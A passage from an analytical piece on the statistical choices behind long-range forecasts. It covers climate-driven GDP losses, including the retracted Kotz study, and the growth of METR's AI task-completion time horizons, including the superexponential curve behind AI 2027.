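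To project the estimate to 2100, the forecaster starts with a scenario for growth without further warming. For each future year, they subtract f at the country's recent average temperature from f at its projected temperature and add the difference to that year's growth. The yearly growth rates then compound. The forecasts below use a high-emissions scenario, in which the world is 4.3°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialization. The method assumes that economies will respond to heat in 2100 as they did in the past.

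### Level or growth

The decisive choice is whether heat lowers the level of output or its growth rate. A hot summer that spoils a harvest lowers the level, and a normal harvest the next year restores it. If the lost income also means that farmers buy fewer tractors, or if the heat contributes to the fall of a government, productivity may suffer and the country may never make up the lost ground. Dell and colleagues put both effects into one equation:

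growth in year t = g + (β + γ)Tₜ − βTₜ₋₁

where g is growth without any temperature effect, β is the effect of one degree on the level of output, γ is its effect on growth, and Tₜ₋₁ is the previous year's temperature. Suppose one year is 1°C warmer than usual. If β is −1% and γ is zero, growth is one percentage point lower that year and one point higher the next, which returns output to its old path. If β is zero and γ is −1%, growth is one point lower that year and then normal, so output stays 1% below its old path for good.

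In the hot year itself, the two cases look identical. They diverge when the warming is permanent.

| Years after a permanent 1°C rise | Loss if the level falls by 1% | Loss if growth falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 25 | 1% | 22% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 75 | 1% | 53% |

The last figure comes from multiplying output by 0.99 seventy-five times, which leaves 47% of it. Warming is gradual, though, and if the reduction in growth rises evenly from zero to 1% over the 75 years, the loss at the end is about 32%.

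Including past temperatures helps to separate the two cases, because the coefficients on this year's and last year's temperature, β + γ and −β, add up to γ. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), which puts the results of recent studies on a common basis, uses the same kind of sum for studies that include past values.

Leaving out last year's temperature can make a level effect look like a growth effect, because warm years tend to follow warm years. Newell and colleagues give a correlation of 0.5 between one year's temperature and the next. If the slope between them is also 0.5, the omitted-variable formula gives a coefficient of −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5% for a pure level effect of −1%. A forecaster who mistook that coefficient for a growth effect and compounded it for 75 years would forecast a loss of 31% when the true loss was 1%.

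### A line and a quadratic

Dell and colleagues used a straight line for f, with one slope for rich countries and another for poor ones. Their data covered 125 countries between 1950 and 2003, and their controls included separate year constants for each region and for poor countries. A year that was 1°C warmer reduced growth by about 1.3 percentage points in poor countries and had no clear effect in rich ones. Estimates based on countries' warming over 10 to 15 years were similar but less precise. They described the evidence for a growth effect as suggestive and wrote that such effects would imply large impacts if they persisted. A loss of 1.3% a year for 75 years would leave a poor country's output 63% lower than it would otherwise have been.

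Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, replaced the straight line with a quadratic. Small-scale studies had found that crop yields and work fall abruptly above thresholds between 20°C and 30°C. They reasoned that a country's year includes many places and hours at different temperatures, and more of these cross the threshold as the average rises, so national output should bend downwards gradually instead of dropping suddenly.

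"Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production" (2015) models economic growth as a quadratic function of temperature, using data from 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. The model includes a constant for each year, shared by all countries, and a quadratic time trend in each country's growth rate. Estimated growth peaks at an average temperature of 13°C. This curve could also explain why a linear model had found no effect in rich countries. These countries lie roughly evenly on both sides of 13°C, so a straight line averages the gains from warming in the cooler ones with the losses in the warmer ones and comes out flat.

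Burke and colleagues forecast that unmitigated warming would leave world output 23% lower in 2100 than it would be without warming, and put the chance of a gain at 29%. Average income in the poorest 40% of countries would be 75% lower, while the richest 20% would gain slightly. The most flexible version of their model, which allowed for delayed effects and for different responses in rich and poor countries, gave a global loss 2.2 times as large.

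The forecast depends heavily on the temperature at which growth peaks, because countries with average temperatures between 10°C and 15°C produced 58% of world output in 2010. The United States, Japan and China all averaged about 14°C. If growth falls by 0.05 percentage points for each squared degree of distance from a peak at 13°C, then 2°C of warming moves these countries from 1 degree above the peak to 3 degrees above it, and their growth falls by 0.05 × (9 − 1) = 0.4 points. After 75 years their output is 26% lower than without warming. Newell and colleagues found a peak of 15.4°C when they used region-year constants and no country trends. With that peak, the same warming moves these countries from 1.4 degrees below it to 0.6 above it. Their growth rises by 0.08 points, and after 75 years their output is 6% higher.

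### Eight hundred specifications

Newell and colleagues used the same data as Burke and colleagues, 6,584 yearly observations, and estimated every combination of these choices:

- Temperature: left out, a line, a quadratic, a cubic or a spline.
- Rainfall: the same five options.
- Persistence: a level effect or a growth effect, each with or without three years of past weather.
- Time controls: year constants for the whole world or for each region, each with no country trend or with a linear, quadratic or cubic one.

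That makes 5 × 5 × 4 × 8 = 800 specifications. They include the preferred model of Burke and colleagues and models very similar to the one Dell and colleagues used. The growth models relate growth to temperature, and the level models relate growth to the change in temperature from the previous year.

The study compared the models by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held out when fitting it. Each model forecast five years from roughly the 20 years before, "backcast" five years from roughly the 20 years after, and predicted a random fifth of the observations from the other four fifths. A model has no year constant for a year outside the data used to fit it, so for the forecasts and backcasts the study subtracted the country and year constants from the data beforehand. These two tests therefore measured how well a model explained a country's departures from its own average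 and from the year's global or regional average, not how well it forecast the world economy.

Growth in the sample has a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points. In the forecasting test, 63% of the models had a typical error larger than that, so forecasting average growth would probably have been more accurate than using them. Models without country trends had errors of 5.0 to 5.4 points, and every model with such trends did worse. Burke and colleagues' preferred model had an error of 6.1 points. They had chosen quadratic trends partly because these fitted the past well, but a quadratic fitted to 20 years of one country's growth can give very inaccurate forecasts for the next five.

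The choice of temperature function hardly affected accuracy. Among the models without trends, the error differed by less than 1% across the five options, including leaving temperature out. Newell and colleagues then tested whether the models were equally accurate, removed the worst one if they were not, and repeated this until the test no longer detected a difference. This left 60 models for the forecasts, 53 for the backcasts and 32 for the random split.

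The sets from the forecasts and backcasts both contained level models, growth models, every temperature function, and models with no temperature effect. The preferred model of Burke and colleagues was in none of the three sets, but all three included an adaptation of the Dell model, which implied that warming would raise world output by 22%.

Small changes to the 2015 specification show how unstable its forecast is.

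| Version of Burke and colleagues' specification | Change in world output by 2100 |
|---|---|
| As published | −23% |
| With a cubic term for temperature | −11% |
| Without country trends | +12% |
| Original form, with 4% fewer observations | −49% |
| Level effect, with 4% fewer observations | −1.9% |

Newell and colleagues lost the 4% of observations because some of their models needed past temperatures. Removing so few observations should not double a reliable estimate, so the 23% figure was fragile even if one accepts every modelling choice behind it.

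Growth and level models that passed the tests still gave very different forecasts. All figures in the table are percentages of world GDP in 2100. The standard deviations cover only models with a curved temperature function.

| | Growth models | Level models |
|---|---|---|
| 95% range, model and parameter uncertainty together | −84 to +359 | −8.5 to +1.8 |
| Standard deviation from model uncertainty | 83 | 2.3 |
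| Standard deviation from parameter uncertainty | 122 | 1.9 |
| Combined standard deviation | 142 | 2.7 |

Most level models forecast a loss of 1% to 3%, in line with older forecasts that add up separate effects. Among the growth models with a curved temperature function, 57% of simulated outcomes were gains. Newell and colleagues considered the growth models' range implausibly large because agriculture, one of the most exposed sectors, makes up only a few percent of world income.

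The level models' narrow range of forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. A level effect can't compound, so these models would give a narrow range even if warming actually affected growth. Similarly, in the Challenger example, the specification with no temperature effect had the smallest standard deviation.

Temperature may still be important despite the cross-validation results. After allowing for the country and region-year constants, even a spline in temperature explained only 0.4% of the variation in growth. A predictor that weak can reduce the typical error by only about 0.2%, which is very hard to detect when growth varies so much. Yet an effect of that size can matter a great deal if it repeats every year until 2100, and the five-year tests are too short to detect slow compounding.

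Country trends make the five-year forecasts worse, but Burke and colleagues included them to keep slow political and economic changes from distorting the estimated effect of temperature. A specification can forecast badly because of its trends and still estimate that effect well. However, an estimate that changes sign when the trends are removed is hard to trust with or without them.

### Does the effect of a hot year last?

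Newell and colleagues' better argument for level models is based on growth models that included past temperatures. In those models, the effect of the current year's temperature and the combined effect of earlier years' temperatures were about equal in size and opposite in sign, which is the pattern of a loss followed by a recovery. Newell and colleagues found the same reversal in the estimates of Dell and colleagues and of Burke and colleagues.

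Burke and colleagues tested whether countries catch up after a hot year and concluded that they do not. Allowing for delayed effects made their estimates less certain, but the average effect of high temperatures remained negative. They noted that economies also fail to catch up after tropical cyclones. Newell and colleagues reran these models with the original data and code. Whether they included one year of past temperatures or as many as five, the total effect on growth was never statistically distinguishable from zero.

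These findings are compatible, since an estimate can be negative while its interval includes zero. The disagreement is over what to assume when the data are inconclusive. People who require clear evidence of a lasting effect will use a level model, while those who worry about underestimating a catastrophe will want to keep the growth models, even though most of the outcomes those models simulate are gains.

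The proposed mechanisms do not settle whether heat has lasting effects on economic growth. Burke and colleagues suggest that hot years reduce savings, which leaves less to invest, and Dell and colleagues found that heat makes irregular changes of national leaders more likely in poor countries. Newell and colleagues call the mechanisms plausible but say that they have little empirical support.

A hot year may also be a poor guide to a hotter climate. Dell and colleagues noted that countries might adapt to lasting warmth, reducing the damage, or that lasting warmth might deplete soils and groundwater, increasing it. *The Economic Impact of Low- and High-Frequency Temperature Changes* (2025) separates slow movements in temperature from yearly fluctuations. In a panel of 50 countries, the slow component had a coefficient of −1.28 in a regression for GDP growth, with a 90% interval from −1.81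 to −0.84. This supports a lasting effect on growth, and slow warming resembles future climate change more than a single hot summer does. But many other things in an economy also change slowly, and the controls may not have removed all their effects.

Estimates from regions within countries also depend heavily on the period over which changes are measured. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) reports a main coefficient on temperature change of −0.006 in yearly data, which is not significant, and −0.35 (standard error 0.18) in one regression on changes over longer periods. Neither number is the full effect, because the model also lets the effect of warming vary with a region's temperature, but yearly data can't be used in place of longer periods here.

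### What GDP leaves out

Even a correct forecast of GDP would omit much of the damage from warming. In a Resources for the Future commentary on an earlier version of the study, Newell and Prest's team noted that roughly half of the damage in previous estimates came from losses outside the market, such as harm to ecosystems and species. Burke and colleagues left out sea-level rise and tropical cyclones because their estimates include only effects that have varied with temperature in the past.

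Even a small percentage of world GDP is a lot of money. Newell and colleagues calculate that 1% was about $800 billion when they wrote and could be 5 to 12 times as much by 2100.

The forecasts also extrapolate beyond observed temperatures. The hottest country in the data of Dell and colleagues, Mauritania, averaged 28.4°C. A forecaster can estimate how warming will affect a cool country from the experience of countries that are already warm, assuming that they respond alike. But nobody has observed a national economy at 32°C, so the forecast for the hottest countries depends on how the fitted curve continues past the data.

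Across their best-performing level models, Newell and colleagues found that each degree of warming lowers output in poor countries by 0.5% to 2.1%, with larger losses in hotter places. The effect was significant at the 10% level above 18°C. They found no significant effect in rich countries.

### A forecast that *Nature* retracted

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, tried to avoid choosing between level and growth effects by estimating how long weather affects growth, instead of assuming that the effects disappear at once or continue forever. They used data from more than 1,600 regions over 40 years, and added daily temperature variability and several measures of rainfall to the usual averages. They forecast that world income would be 19% lower within 26 years than without climate change, regardless of future emissions. They described their estimate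 of how long the effects last as a lower bound.

The article appeared in *Nature*, and other researchers cited it 168 times (Retraction Watch, 2025). The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used it to update its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

In August 2025, *Nature* published a critique by Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who had also co-written the 2015 forecast. They pointed out that the Kotz model implied a 62% loss of world GDP by 2100, about three times earlier estimates. Without the data from Uzbekistan, the forecast was close to the earlier ones.

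According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the data set mistakenly converted Uzbek output for 1995 to 1999 at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for differences in prices. Figures from 2000 on came from another source, so output appeared to jump between 1999 and 2000. In a least-squares fit, a few false jumps can outweigh hundreds of ordinary observations.

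In a second critique, Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, argued that the results were not statistically significant after a proper correction for the correlation between neighbouring regions. Such regions have similar weather and closely linked economies, so 1,600 of them contain much less information than 1,600 independent observations would.

Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, added a quadratic term to the time controls, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. Their central estimate of economic loss by mid-century fell from 19% to 17%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%.

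PIK says the new model is less sensitive to Uzbekistan, since leaving the country out now gives an estimate inside the main uncertainty range. But PIK reports the combined effect of correcting the data and adding a trend term, and changing the trends alone turned the 2015 forecast of a 23% loss into a 12% gain. The small change in the central estimate therefore doesn't show that the data error was unimportant.

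*Nature* retracted the article on 3 December 2025. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Retraction Watch, the changes were "too substantial for a correction". According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the team took responsibility for the error and planned to submit a new version for peer review. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection, because distant regions can also be correlated if they belong to the same economic zone. The authors replied that the correlations weaken with distance.

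Some recent forecasts are still very large. *The Global Geography of Long-Term Projected Macroeconomic Damages from Chronic Physical Risk* (Schneider, 2026), a working paper from the EDHEC Climate Institute, estimates regional growth effects and compounds them over time. It forecasts that output per head will be up to 70% lower by the end of the century under high emissions, with the largest losses in the tropics. This result assumes that the growth effects are permanent, which Newell and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out.

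### Cleaner data and a wider search

Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026), in *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels*, looked for errors like the Uzbek one before estimating anything. An older version of a regional data set showed output per head in Madrid falling by almost 90% in 1995, but a later version showed a 5% rise. In another data set, the growth rates of former Soviet republics from 1960 to 1985 were perfectly correlated because someone had filled the gaps with a formula. Some extreme values were real but unrelated to climate, such as the 65% fall in Iraq's output per head in 1991, during the Gulf War.

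They also replaced the polynomial country trends with flexible curves that follow each country's slow changes without assuming a particular shape. They expanded the possible predictors from average temperature and rainfall to 59 weather variables, including humidity, wind and the number of people affected by cyclones. Including each variable and its square, for the current year and each of the previous five years, gave 59 × 2 × 6 = 708 candidates. They selected among these with several methods, including the lasso, and tested the results on data not used in the estimation.

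Average temperature and its square, the predictors used in the 2015 forecast, had no predictive power. The most consistent predictor was the square of the previous year's maximum specific humidity, a measure of the water vapour in the air. An economic effect is plausible, because humid heat is harder to work in and moist air can bring extreme rain. But this predictor was the best of 708 candidates, so its success may be partly due to luck, and even the best models predicted poorly.

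Schötz and colleagues suggest that the relation between climate and growth may change over time. If it does, a response estimated from the past six decades may not hold until 2100, whether climate affects the level of output or its growth. Burke and colleagues and Newell and colleagues had each compared the earlier and later parts of the record and found no significant change in the response to temperature, but their estimates are so imprecise that these comparisons could easily miss a large change.

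## Forecasts of the length of tasks that AI can complete

Economists who forecast the cost of warming start from an existing statistic, GDP. No agency publishes a comparable figure for the capability of AI systems, so researchers have to estimate one before they can forecast it. The best-known estimate is the *time horizon* from METR, a research non-profit. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR uses one functional form to estimate each system's horizon, and forecasters use another to extend the horizons into the future. Both choices affect the forecast, but the second matters far more at distant dates.

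### One system's horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The January 2026 version has 228 tasks in 79 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. To time each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt it and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

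Each AI system attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logit model from the Challenger analyses with the logarithm of task length in place of temperature. On this curve, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours and β about 0.6, so the 80% horizon was about 1.2 hours.

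A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people do. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

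### Other curves through the same results

The logistic curve implies almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. With a 12-hour horizon, a one-minute task has a 0.14% chance of failure if the slope is 1 and 1.9% if it is 0.6. A few such failures are therefore extremely unlikely under the steeper curve, so fitting the model to data that include them flattens the curve at every length.

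Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this record is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

In a comparison that METR published in March 2026, Barry tried these alternatives:

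- A logistic curve with a single slope for all systems.
- A logistic curve multiplied by 0.995, so that some chance of failure always remains, and a variant that allows repeated attempts at a task to have similar results.
- A Cauchy curve, which leaves a much larger chance of failure on short tasks.
- A Weibull survival curve, which treats failure like a death in a medical study.
- Logistic and Cauchy curves estimated by least squares, which reduces the influence of surprising failures.
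- Flexible fits that assume no formula, including a monotone spline, a local regression and a rolling average.

For Opus 4.6, most alternatives lowered the estimated 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and raised the estimated 80% horizon, by up to 100%. The estimates for other systems changed less. Opus 4.6 was the strongest system at the time and the suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the data did little to constrain the far end of its curve.

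Barry also tested the curves on held-out data by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and forecasting each system's results on it. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the smallest error on both of his measures. Estimating a separate slope for each system seems to add more noise than information, as including a weak predictor can. The original logistic, the Weibull and the local regression had similar errors. The shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12.

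Errors in the human times may matter as much as the choice of curve. Barry estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high, and this inflates the highest horizons. To correct for this, he added more noise to the times, measured how the horizon rose and extended that trend back to zero noise.

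| Curve | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Logistic with a ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

After the correction, the four curves nearly agree, but the correction is itself a shaky extrapolation. When Barry added about as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled.

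The last column leaves out the publicly available tasks. Without any noise correction, this cuts the logistic estimate from 12 hours to 7.2, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on a few machine-learning tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. These few tasks changed the estimate more than any change of curve did, and Barry considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The published 95% interval, which accounts for that choice, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

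The 80% horizon is even less reliable. METR (2026) called it "kind of an afterthought" in January. A curve with two parameters cannot fit high and low success rates separately, so a system that improves on hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. The definition is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a randomly chosen task. A Bayesian reanalysis from February 2026 found that tasks of the same human length vary in difficulty for AI, with one standard deviation equivalent to making a task 4.7 times longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it put the 80% horizon at about 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second. METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

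### Whether every tenfold increase is the same

All of Barry's formulas assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced that assumption with a spline that all 26 systems share:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log t)

where α is the system's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Their second model adds a separate difficulty for each task, centred on f. This approach, item-response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together.

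The fitted f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in the flat range are about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's graph shows both as tenfold increases.

Both models forecast held-out task families better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the three curves almost coincide, so the reanalysis changes the earlier part of the trend more than the latest points. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

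Their more important warning for forecasters is that nobody knows whether f stays straight beyond 30 hours. If it flattens, horizons could jump even if ability keeps improving at the same pace, and if it steepens, they could stall. A bend in the horizon trend therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the pace of AI progress has changed.

Changing the functional form can also make little difference. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the logistic with an exponential decay of success on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two forms gave similar rankings of AI systems and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

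*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on 29 November 2026 by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examined how uncertainty in the human times affects the trend. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

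This is because multiplying every horizon by the same number raises or lowers the line on a logarithmic graph without tilting it. An error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast date by about five months if horizons double every four months. But an error that grows with task length would tilt the line. If the contractors who took the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, the long tasks would have misleadingly short times. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

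### From horizons to dates

METR fits an exponential trend to the horizons by release date. In 2025 it compared this with linear and hyperbolic trends on systems from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejected a logistic trend because growth had shown no sign of slowing, so it could not estimate a ceiling from the data.

A forecaster who has chosen an exponential must still decide which years to fit it to. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 systems. The new horizons mostly fell within the old uncertainty intervals, but the trend through them was steeper. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimated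 that horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were devoting a sizable share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

The forecast of when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, depends on the assumed doubling time. Growing from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, which is about 15 months if each doubling takes four months and about 27 if each takes seven. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in spring 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one.

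The starting point matters less, unless its error is large. Starting from the shared-slope estimate of 8.4 hours, the wait is 17 or 30 months, depending on the doubling time. Starting from the ends of METR's interval, it is 20 or 35 months for 5.3 hours and 5 or 9 months for 66 hours.

In January 2026, when the best system had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40. She estimated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but raised her median in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast looked much too low. A four-month doubling time from late November 2025 would have given about 48 hours at the end of 2026, above her 80th percentile.

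She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The suite was least able to measure the strongest recent systems, which are the most useful for judging whether a trend is bending.

### Four paths with the same fit

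The February 2026 reanalysis modeled ability as one of four functions of release date: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons), a quadratic, a power law, or a saturating curve.

The four paths fitted almost equally well. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened, were all 0.067. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points on a logarithmic scale, and adding METR's older data narrowed that difference to about three points.

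The saturating path almost never reached a one-month horizon. An equal mixture of the quadratic and the power law gave an average date of about April 2031 for a horizon of 125 years of human work at 80% success, and the straight line gave a date roughly 1.7 years later. Changing the definition of 80% success moved the date by only 0.9 years, although it had changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by a factor of more than 20.

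The four paths need not be equally plausible. The saturating path requires growth to stop soon after a period in which it had, if anything, accelerated. But the reason for giving it a low weight has to come from outside the data, such as from knowledge of computing budgets or training methods.

### The curve in *AI 2027*

Much of the public argument about this choice concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. One of the timeline models behind the scenario estimated the horizon that a superhuman coder would need and when METR's trend would reach it. The model gave substantial weight to a *superexponential* curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

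If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. As n grows, this approaches 10T, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, like von Foerster's world population. The table gives the number of months from a 12-hour horizon.

| Target horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
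| 167 hours, a working month | 27 | 15 | 13 |
| 2,000 hours, a working year | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| 250,000 hours, 125 working years | 100 | 57 | 31 |
| Infinite | never | never | 40 |

For tasks that take a month of work, the superexponential forecasts nearly the same date as an exponential with a four-month doubling time, and the date depends mainly on the doubling time chosen. For tasks that take 125 years of work, the superexponential forecasts a date more than two years earlier than that exponential does.

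In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a critique of the model. A central objection was that under the superexponential curve, the forecast barely depends on how capable AI systems are at the start. In the table, cutting the starting horizon from 12 hours to 12 minutes delays the 125-year mark by about 24 months under the four-month exponential, but by only about four months under the superexponential, from 31 to 35. The blogger also argued that the case for accelerating growth did not justify this particular curve, and that the model as a whole fit METR's earlier horizons poorly.

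Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he still thought superexponential growth plausible. If AI systems will one day match people on tasks of any length, their horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which cannot happen under exponential growth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the detail of the critique but did not think it made the forecast unreasonable. He also found superexponential growth plausible, since a system that can handle month-long projects has most of the skills needed for longer ones.

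Lifland's argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential is sound, but it doesn't show that the change has begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, as the curve assumes. If each doubling took 5% less time instead, the projected horizon would become infinite after 80 months rather than 40. Greenblatt's sequence of 210, 185 and 135 days looks like steady acceleration, but a single structural break around 2024, from a slow exponential to a fast one, would produce a similar sequence.

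Changing the outcome variable can also produce a superexponential. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so instead of the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, a forecaster can estimate the length at which it is as reliable as a person. That length becomes infinite once the system's success rate falls no faster with task length than a person's does. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes this approach. In a comment, its author argued that METR's fixed 50% and 80% thresholds probably understate the rate of progress, but conceded that the horizons are quite sensitive to the human times used for comparison. A stronger human baseline moved the projected date of parity from early to late 2026.

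The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, replaced its original model in December 2025 with one that relates horizons to "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. These and other changes moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

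A plain exponential gives a later date than the project's model, because the model allows progress to accelerate. Going from an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours to one of 2,000 hours is about 10.7 doublings, which at four months each would take 43 months, until September 2029.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their reliance on horizons had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They also wrote that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other predictors, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers, and preferred the speed-up. This method also relies on an assumption about growth, because it extrapolates the speed-up's doubling time.

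### Where the forecasts stood in November 2026

The next large change came from new evidence about the pace of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate how much AI was accelerating work at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

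Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI-driven part of this acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of the team's forecasters now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

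In the same team's scorecard, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and they revised this to about 75% in July. The scorecard covers many published indicators, while the November update concerns how much AI speeds up research inside one company.

Whether the data show an acceleration also depends on which systems are included. Mowshowitz notes that with publicly available systems alone, one can argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. That argument no longer works when the systems that Anthropic uses internally are added. Outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case for acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of this evidence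 had several plausible interpretations.

METR published its new capability measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but AI systems were weaker on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

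### Whether the trend carries over to real work

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR's original tasks are all of that kind. Nathan Witkin criticized the tasks as unrealistic in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone who already knows the project. It has also found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of an automatic test. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

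*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI in their own work. At 80% success, extrapolations of METR's benchmark gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high for both companies.

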